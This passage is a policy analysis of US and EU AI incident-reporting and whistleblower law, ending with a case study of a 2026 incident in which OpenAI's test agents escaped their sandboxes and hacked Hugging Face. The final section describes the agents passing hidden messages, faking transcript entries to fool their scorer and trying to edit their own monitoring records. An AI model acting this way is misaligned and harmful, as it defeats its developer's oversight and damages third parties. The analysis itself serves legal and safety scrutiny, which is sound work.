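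### A ban on state rules that is wider than the federal duty

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's preemption as matched to the functions the act takes over, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. For incident reporting, however, the preemption is broader than the federal duty. States could no longer require reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation" or of other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, though the federal duty covers neither as such. If a model's safeguards against bioweapons failed for a week and nobody exploited the gap, the developer might owe no federal report, and no state could require one. States also could not impose most of the wider duty that Arnold and Llerena propose.

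The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a system for receiving reports, but the ban on state rules has no delayed start. For up to six months, a developer might therefore have nowhere to send an ordinary incident report, although the 24-hour duty to tell law enforcement would still apply.

The bill bars laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its obligations, in force since January 2026, aren't new. The sponsors' summary shows that they meant the bill to cover these obligations too, but a court would start from the text.

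State officials would keep some role. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and could then sue over violations, but only if the Under Secretary writes regulations for the opt-in, which the bill allows but doesn't require. California's Attorney General could end up receiving reports of stolen weights that SB 53 doesn't require today, but the state would lose its power to decide what goes in them.

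### Reports from outside evaluators

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft add a source of reports besides developers and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

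Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning a risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA, the 72 hours would start when the evaluator's assessment ends. An evaluator who spotted the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment might have no duty to report it until the assessment was over. Even the FRONTIER Act's version is slow for an imminent danger, given that a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident threatening one person's life after discovering it.

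The evaluator's duty is valuable because it doesn't depend on the developer's judgment of its own model. But it applies only to imminent mass-casualty or billion-dollar risks, so few near misses would be reported under it.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override state and local reporting rules. Baker Botts describes the framework behind the draft as covering only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Smaller frontier developers must now report to California, but they would have no one to report to if the draft also lifted state duties from companies outside its scope.

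In June Anthropic had said it would oppose preemption unless the federal law was "at least as strong" as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Whether Anthropic's draft meets that test depends partly on the trigger and the penalty. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Anthropic has a stake in that design because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that summer.

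### Federal compliance under California's own law

SB 53 already offers a way for developers to file one report without preemption. Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report to California.

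A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to Cal OES. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with California's reporting section, and failing to meet it violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

Congress does not need to act, because a guidance document is enough. CAISI could publish voluntary reporting guidance, Cal OES could designate it, and any developer that opted in would be legally bound to follow it, though only in California.

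The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify as substantially equivalent to California's because they have a shorter deadline and a wider trigger, but the act would also stop California from enforcing its own law. The June draft is less likely to qualify. Its 15-day deadline matched California's, but it didn't cover deception of the developer, so Cal OES could reasonably refuse to call it substantially equivalent.

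Designation leaves California free to widen its own duty later. If the state began requiring reports of every sandbox escape, a narrower federal standard would no longer be equivalent, and developers would again have to follow two sets of rules. A company that fears future state laws will therefore still want preemption.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

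The elections changed who will write the next version. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would make developers promptly report failures of critical safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities, as well as loss of control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another Senate draft on catastrophic risk, by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

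Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would widen incident reporting and preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. The federal duty would become a minimum, so California could still require reports of near misses that Congress had left out. Developers would lose the single definition that Obernolte has promised them, and courts would have to decide which law is stricter when a state's law sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

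Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. She would probably need Republican votes to get it through the Senate, and then President Trump's signature, since the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

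## Whistleblower law and whether insiders use it

Every reporting duty now in force leaves the developer to decide first whether an incident must be reported. If a company's lawyers conclude that a model's deception didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely, no official sees the logs they relied on. One answer is to rely on employees who saw the same logs and may disagree. An engineer who knows that her employer should have filed a report can give an attorney general the grounds for suspicion needed to start an investigation.

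Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the less authorities regulate an industry, the more they depend on insiders. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, use tips to decide what to look for and would miss much misconduct without them.

Relying on insiders also puts very little burden on a well-run company, and the legislature doesn't have to predict every kind of incident, because an engineer can recognise a danger that no statute lists. But the engineer has to know whether the law covers her, and she may lose her job if she guesses wrong.

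### Who may speak under SB 53, and about what

California put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in its Labor Code, separate from the law's reporting duties. They give the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It is unclear how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover much of a developer's staff, including everyone in information security, because unauthorised access to a model's weights can lead to a critical safety incident. The Labor Code's definition of such an incident, as the institute quotes it, even includes weight theft that causes only a loss of property, which the reporting duty leaves out. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its few members who work on catastrophic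 risks. A court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer who maintains training software and notices that a model has switched off its monitor can't be sure that she is covered.

A covered employee may disclose a violation of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules. She may also disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" what she discloses.

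According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the law protects an employee who goes to a federal authority or to California's Attorney General. Inside the company, she may tell someone who has authority over her, or a fellow covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public, and the institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for a protected disclosure, or use a policy or contract to prevent one.

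The list also omits Cal OES, the agency that receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees could assume it is the right agency to tell, because it runs a public portal for reporting critical safety incidents. But a safety researcher who used the portal to warn of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would probably lack the protection she would have had by telling the Attorney General.

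Developers must notify covered employees of these rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice each year. A company that sends yearly notices has to decide who should get them, and its choice of recipients may be the clearest sign to staff of whom it considers covered.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must also set up an internal process for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously. It must send the person who made the disclosure a monthly update. Every quarter, it must give its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing, a summary of the disclosures and its responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint, or for a director who ignored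 one to claim later that the board wasn't told.

An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. So a junior researcher with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the procedure exactly, be identified, lose her job and have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who files a complaint may well be identified. If six people had access to the log that the complaint describes, the company has a short list of suspects, and the institute points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company to look for the author. The act also doesn't explain what makes an internal process "reasonable". A company could have its own lawyers run the process, and because their duty is to the company, employees might reasonably keep quiet.

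### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up, so the burden of proof can decide a case. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A poor performance review written a month after the disclosure would probably not meet that standard, but a series of poor reviews from before the disclosure might.

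A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Greenberg Traurig advises employers that covered employees may recover damages for any harm they suffer, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages. It predicts long litigation over which remedies are available. An employee deciding whether to risk a well-paid job therefore can't know what a successful claim would be worth.

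The state's penalty for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI. Greenberg Traurig mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million in its advice on non-compliance, but that maximum applies to SB 53's transparency and reporting rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes. Only a lawsuit by the employee could cost it a significant sum.

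### A right to report and a duty to report

SB 53 requires AI developers to report incidents but only permits their employees to do so. The reporting laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union also place their duties on developers, and none of these laws requires an individual employee to tell a government anything. If an engineer stays silent while her employer hides a reportable incident, the company has broken SB 53 but she hasn't, though her contract may require her to tell a manager. Members of the public may also choose to report incidents.

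The employee's right and the company's duty also cover different events. A developer doesn't have to report stolen weights to California if nobody has been hurt, but a security engineer there who has reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe could still warn the Attorney General. Employees can therefore choose to report some dangers that the company doesn't have to report because they haven't yet caused an injury.

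In other cases the company has a duty to report before the employee has clear protection. If a model breaks a technician's wrist after people lose control of it, the company must report the injury to Cal OES within 15 days. Until the deadline, the company hasn't broken the rule, and one broken wrist isn't a catastrophe, so a colleague who goes to the Attorney General in the first week may be unprotected. If the company misses the deadline, the colleague can disclose its failure to report.

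But the employee would have to know that the company had failed to report the incident. Incident reports are confidential, and a company needn't tell its staff that it has filed one. The institute thinks this gives companies a useful incentive to keep employees informed, since informed employees are less likely to contact the Attorney General by mistake. The reasonable cause standard also helps the employee, because her manager's refusal to say whether the company had filed a report might be enough to meet it.

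### What Labor Code 1102.5 still covers

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is older than SB 53 and covers every employee in every industry. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. She may tell any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. Cal OES is a government agency, so she can report a violation there.

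SB 53 made this older statute much more useful by turning several of developers' voluntary practices into legal obligations. Section 1102.5 now protects an accountant at a large frontier developer who has no responsibility for safety but reports that the company has published a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or isn't following its own published safety framework, because either would violate California law. The institute considers this the major success of SB 53's whistleblower provisions. It probably matters more than the new category of covered employee, since nobody has to litigate what an employee is responsible for.

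The two sets of protections apply differently to the same facts:

| What the employee reports to the Attorney General | Covered employee under SB 53 | Any employee under section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A large frontier developer's misleading public statement about catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected |
| A critical safety incident that the company failed to report on time | Protected | Protected |
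| Stolen weights, with no injury so far but a danger of mass casualties | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Only if the company also broke a law |
| A flaw that might let a model kill 20 people | Not protected as a danger | Only if the company also broke a law |

Both columns assume that the employee has reasonable cause for her belief.

### Contractors, evaluators and the 50-death threshold

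Neither California provision covers contractors. Frontier developers use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so some of the workers most likely to discover dangerous behaviour have no protection when they report it. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the law's narrower eligibility and weaker safeguards to late amendments. A contractor who had worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee, but she would have to do so before the court considered the retaliation.

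Outside evaluators are also unprotected. A developer can punish an evaluation firm without firing anyone, by ending its contract or refusing it access to the next model. This gap will matter more if evaluators spend more time inside the companies, where they would see much more than visiting testers do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California gives embedded evaluators no more protection than visiting testers for talking about what they see.

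A covered employee who relies on the catastrophic-risk provision must also have reason to fear harm above SB 53's thresholds, so on a literal reading a risk of 49 deaths is too small. The institute calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that it will deter people from reporting, because nobody can precisely calculate the casualties from a new kind of failure. The provision excludes cyberattacks directed by a person. An engineer who learns that customers are using a model to attack hospitals therefore can't rely on it, however many patients are in danger. She may still be able to report a crime under section 1102.5.

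One reason to set a high threshold is that safety teams argue constantly about acceptable risk, and a company can't run them if whoever loses an argument may take confidential plans to the state. The requirement of a specific and substantial danger already excludes these ordinary disagreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts haven't required a looming catastrophe. That experience makes the additional 50-death test hard to justify.

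### New York's portal

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The bill as introduced included them, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed them.

Workers lost less from this than they would have in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects contractors and covers dangers to public health and safety as well as violations of law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it can apply to a serious risk to even one person. A red-teamer on contract in New York may therefore have better protection than a permanent engineer in California.

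In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure portal, where they can stay anonymous. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert applies to any worker with inside knowledge and doesn't name a company or an investigation.

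The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so New York Attorney General Letitia James can't yet use a tip to show a violation of it. Other laws she can use now, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, include the SHIELD Act, New York's data-security law, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over hacking. An employee who knew that an AI agent had broken into another company's network during a test could therefore have something useful to report, even if nobody was injured.

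The portal makes retaliation harder by keeping the source secret, but it adds no other protection, and secrecy works only if the information itself doesn't reveal who supplied it. The tips can go to a dedicated AI unit that James announced on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). California's Attorney General can also receive disclosures about catastrophic risk, but the institute finds no clear mandate for that office to act on one unless somebody has broken the law.

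### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No US federal statute specifically protects AI workers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and protect disclosures on two subjects.

The first is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. No theft has to have occurred, so a contractor's account left active a day too long might qualify. This makes the category far wider than any reporting duty on developers.

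The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The latter covers reports of the company's failure to respond, which is slightly narrower than the reports of the danger itself that summaries of the bill tend to describe. If a company began fixing a dangerous flaw the day after its engineers found it, an employee who then told a senator might have no failure to report. She would still be protected if she reasonably believed that the fix was inadequate.

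Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the model that escaped from its test environment and reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape and warned the government. Under the bill, she would have needed a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI wasn't dealing with it properly, but she wouldn't have needed to predict 50 casualties.

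The bill also lets workers report to more people and bodies than SB 53 does. They can inform a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor, and can testify or help with an investigation. The bill does not let them go to the press.

A worker who suffers retaliation would proceed as follows:

1. She files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under the procedures and burdens of proof that already apply to airline whistleblowers.
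2. If the Secretary hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her own bad faith, she may sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury.
3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) overstates the time workers would have when it says the bill gives them six years to file a claim. The bill also bars a lawsuit more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts, and someone who has just lost her job usually knows them at once. The airline rules for the first step ordinarily allow only 90 days. A worker who relied on the six-year figure could lose a good claim.

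Double back pay is a stronger deterrent than California's $10,000 penalty. If a developer fired an engineer who earned $400,000 a year and she went nine months without work, she could recover $600,000 plus interest. But AI companies pay staff much of their compensation in shares, and the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes the shares she would have received had she stayed.

The bill would also bar employment agreements from waiving these rights or forcing a worker into private arbitration before she sought a remedy. Without that rule, a company could settle disputes privately, and other employees would never learn that a colleague had raised the same concern.

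The bill still has two gaps. Luskin wants its definition of an AI violation to include a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures, and cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. California law already covers much of this because it requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. The bill also protects evaluators poorly. It defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for her work, so an evaluation firm's employee would have a claim against her own firm but probably not against a developer that cut the firm off.

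The bill has had broad support but no floor vote. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that around the same time Rand Paul stopped a bill on emergency shutdowns, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements.

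In June, Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. If the amendment fails, the senators will have to start again in January.

### European rules for people who report violations

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to violations of that act from 2 August 2026. The directive also covers contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former workers, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for their connection with the whistleblower, a much wider group than California protects. The institute points out that California's SB 53 lacks comparable protection for colleagues and relatives,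 which matters because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI and a company could put pressure on one through the other.

Under the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel that acknowledges reports within seven days and gives feedback within three months. A worker can instead go straight to the authorities, and she can go public if they don't act in time or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then retaliates, it has to prove that it had another reason for its actions. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill has a similar exception for going public.

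The directive's weakness is that it protects workers only when they report conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules, not when they report a danger that the AI Act doesn't address. A worker would be protected if she disclosed that a developer had failed to report a serious incident. To disclose that a model had nearly caused one, she would have to identify another obligation the company had breached, such as its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

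In November 2025, the AI Office opened its own online tool where people who work with a model provider can report suspected violations in any official EU language. They can answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously, so an official who receives an unclear tip about a sandbox escape can ask which model was involved, which is rarely possible with an anonymous letter.

Most of the people with something to report about American models work in California, and the European protection may not help them much. National courts in EU countries enforce the directive, but a researcher dismissed in San Francisco would normally sue there. The AI Office isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists, and whether it counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5 is uncertain. Her main protection would probably be the tool's secrecy.

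### What AI employees have done

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example of a developer discouraging its staff from speaking out. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

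That summer Grassley's office obtained a letter in which whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. According to Luskin's summary, the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

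Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. The signers asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements covering criticism about risk, create an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate public warnings when other routes had failed. SB 53 now requires something like the anonymous process at large frontier developers, though it doesn't have to reach independent experts. It also bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities it lists. But Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and SB 53 doesn't prohibit an agreement that restricts only public criticism. If OpenAI revived its old terms in that form, a departing employee would face much the same choice he did.

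Companies' own whistleblowing policies could cover what the law doesn't, if employees could read them before they needed them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's index of AI safety practices found that only OpenAI, of seven developers, had published its full policy, and that it had done so only after the reports on its exit agreements. Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers some encouragement to tell workers about the policy every year, which it treats as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk.

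Disputes over individual dismissals show why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied any connection with her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that other employees will draw their own conclusion. Whoever is right, SB 53 would offer her little help. Harm to children from a consumer product is not a catastrophic risk under the law, so she would have to show that she had reported a violation.

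Insiders again took their concerns public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. On 29 September, as Lau and colleagues describe, the New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees had warned their executives about poor supervision of the company's model tests, and that the executives had put the release schedule first. Those employees had apparently raised their concerns inside the company first.

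These cases suggest that some AI employees will take considerable risks to warn others, but they are weaker evidence that whistleblower law is working. Coxon warned about the industry's whole direction, not about an incident that his employer had hidden, and he had already given up the job that a retaliation law would protect. The OpenAI employees' concerns were closer to what a regulator needs, but they reached the public through a newspaper, a route that SB 53 doesn't protect.

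The public hears about leaks but not confidential disclosures, so engineers may have written to California's Attorney General this year without anyone outside the office knowing. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year from 1 January 2027. Even a count of those reports would be better evidence of whether insiders use the law than anything available now.

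### Studies of corporate fraud

Researchers have studied whistleblowing in finance for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds revealed by someone outside top management, more than auditors or the SEC did.

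The 17% figure is a reason to doubt that insiders can be the main check on developers. Many employees at a large company could have noticed something wrong with its accounts, but in most cases someone other than an employee exposed the fraud. The share of all frauds that employees expose is probably even lower, because the study could include only frauds that somebody eventually discovered.

Of the employee whistleblowers whom the researchers could identify by name, 82% said that their company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their responsibilities. Some may have misjudged their employer's motives, and whistleblowers whose names become public may suffer more than those who stay anonymous. Even so, a colleague who saw what happened to them would have good reason to keep quiet.

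Money seems to encourage insiders to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The law applies often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. The gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain all of it. Luskin's figures also suggest that money matters. Whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. That is a share of successful recoveries under a law that pays informants, so it doesn't show that insiders expose 70% of fraud.

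The evidence that protection works without a reward is weaker. Dyck and his colleagues found no rise in the share of frauds that employees exposed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff of listed companies from retaliation, although their data cover only two years after the Act. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of retaliation costs more directly in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). They used increases in unemployment benefits, which states made at different times and which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. When benefits rose, workers filed more complaints about workplace safety with the federal regulator. Protection can evidently encourage people to speak if it reduces what they stand to lose, but the right to bring a lawsuit that may take years and yield an uncertain sum may not reduce that loss by much.

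AI employees differ from the people in these studies. Many could find another well-paid job within weeks, so dismissal is less frightening, but a few companies do most frontier work, and a reputation for disloyalty at one could hurt an employee's chances at the others. Fraud also tends to leave records that show a clear violation, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous has to defend a judgement, perhaps against colleagues who know as much as she does.

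Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards, and copying the SEC's scheme wouldn't easily fix that. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a tip about a single violation would earn nothing. Even without the SEC's minimum, the informant would get at most $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign.

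## Which of the 2026 incidents had to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's reporting duty had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it didn't apply. The breach caused no known physical injury, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm.

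### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model got around their isolation, found a way to leave each other messages, and started searching other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

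They reached Hugging Face on 10 July. Over the next few days they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained some private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

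Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. It had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 9 July an agent also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that the agents had used accounts on four services during the attack.

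Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it made contact to have some credentials revoked and found that they no longer worked.

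### The deception category, element by element

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents, but the definition also requires a death or bodily injury. No one reported an injury from stolen weights, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the deception category and found doubt about nearly every part of it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, have since examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings, which settle some of the doubts and raise others.

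**Deceptive techniques.** It wasn't public in July that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, so that their cheating would look like honest work. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contain such false entries. But the ones the investigators saw were trials that a reader would easily notice, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

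**Against the developer.** The agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their answers. This can probably count as deceiving OpenAI, because the company relies on such programs to learn what its models have done. A narrower reading would count only the deception of a person, but then a developer that automated all its oversight would never have a deception to report.

**To subvert controls or monitoring.** Some agents tried to edit the records of their own actions, which would undermine monitoring. Greenblatt reports no successful change to the master copy between 7 and 13 July, the period the investigators studied. A failed attempt may still count, since "to subvert" describes an aim. It is less clear that the agents had this aim, because an agent that falsifies a record to get a better score isn't necessarily trying to escape oversight. The sandbox escape did defeat a control,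 but the agents did it by exploiting software flaws, which needn't involve deception.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill inside a sandbox. OpenAI could answer that hacking often involves deception, so a hacking test elicits both, but the test wasn't designed to make agents falsify OpenAI's own records.

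Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The breach did limited financial damage, and a similar one would kill 50 people only after a long chain of further events. They also point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat.

There is also a reasonable case that the incident had to be reported, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

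The category's wording is also hard to apply because the deception has to show the increased risk. The most alarming conduct in this incident was the break-in, but the clearest deception was the false transcript entries. A lawyer for the developer could argue that these were separate acts and that neither meets the whole definition. A regulator could reply that hiding the method and carrying out the attack were part of one effort, since the agents most often joined the attack to learn how to trick the scorer.

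A company could therefore decide in good faith not to report the breach. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it made the connection, the 15 days to report it ended on 4 August. METR and Redwood did not publish their findings on deception until 26 August. OpenAI already had the transcripts, but someone had to read them for signs of deception before the company could apply the definition.

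California may still receive more information about the incident confidentially. OpenAI promised to take it to its internal safety committees for review under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. If that review includes an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, OpenAI must summarize that assessment in its next regular submission to Cal OES, even if the breach itself wasn't reportable.

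### What Cal OES told the Assembly

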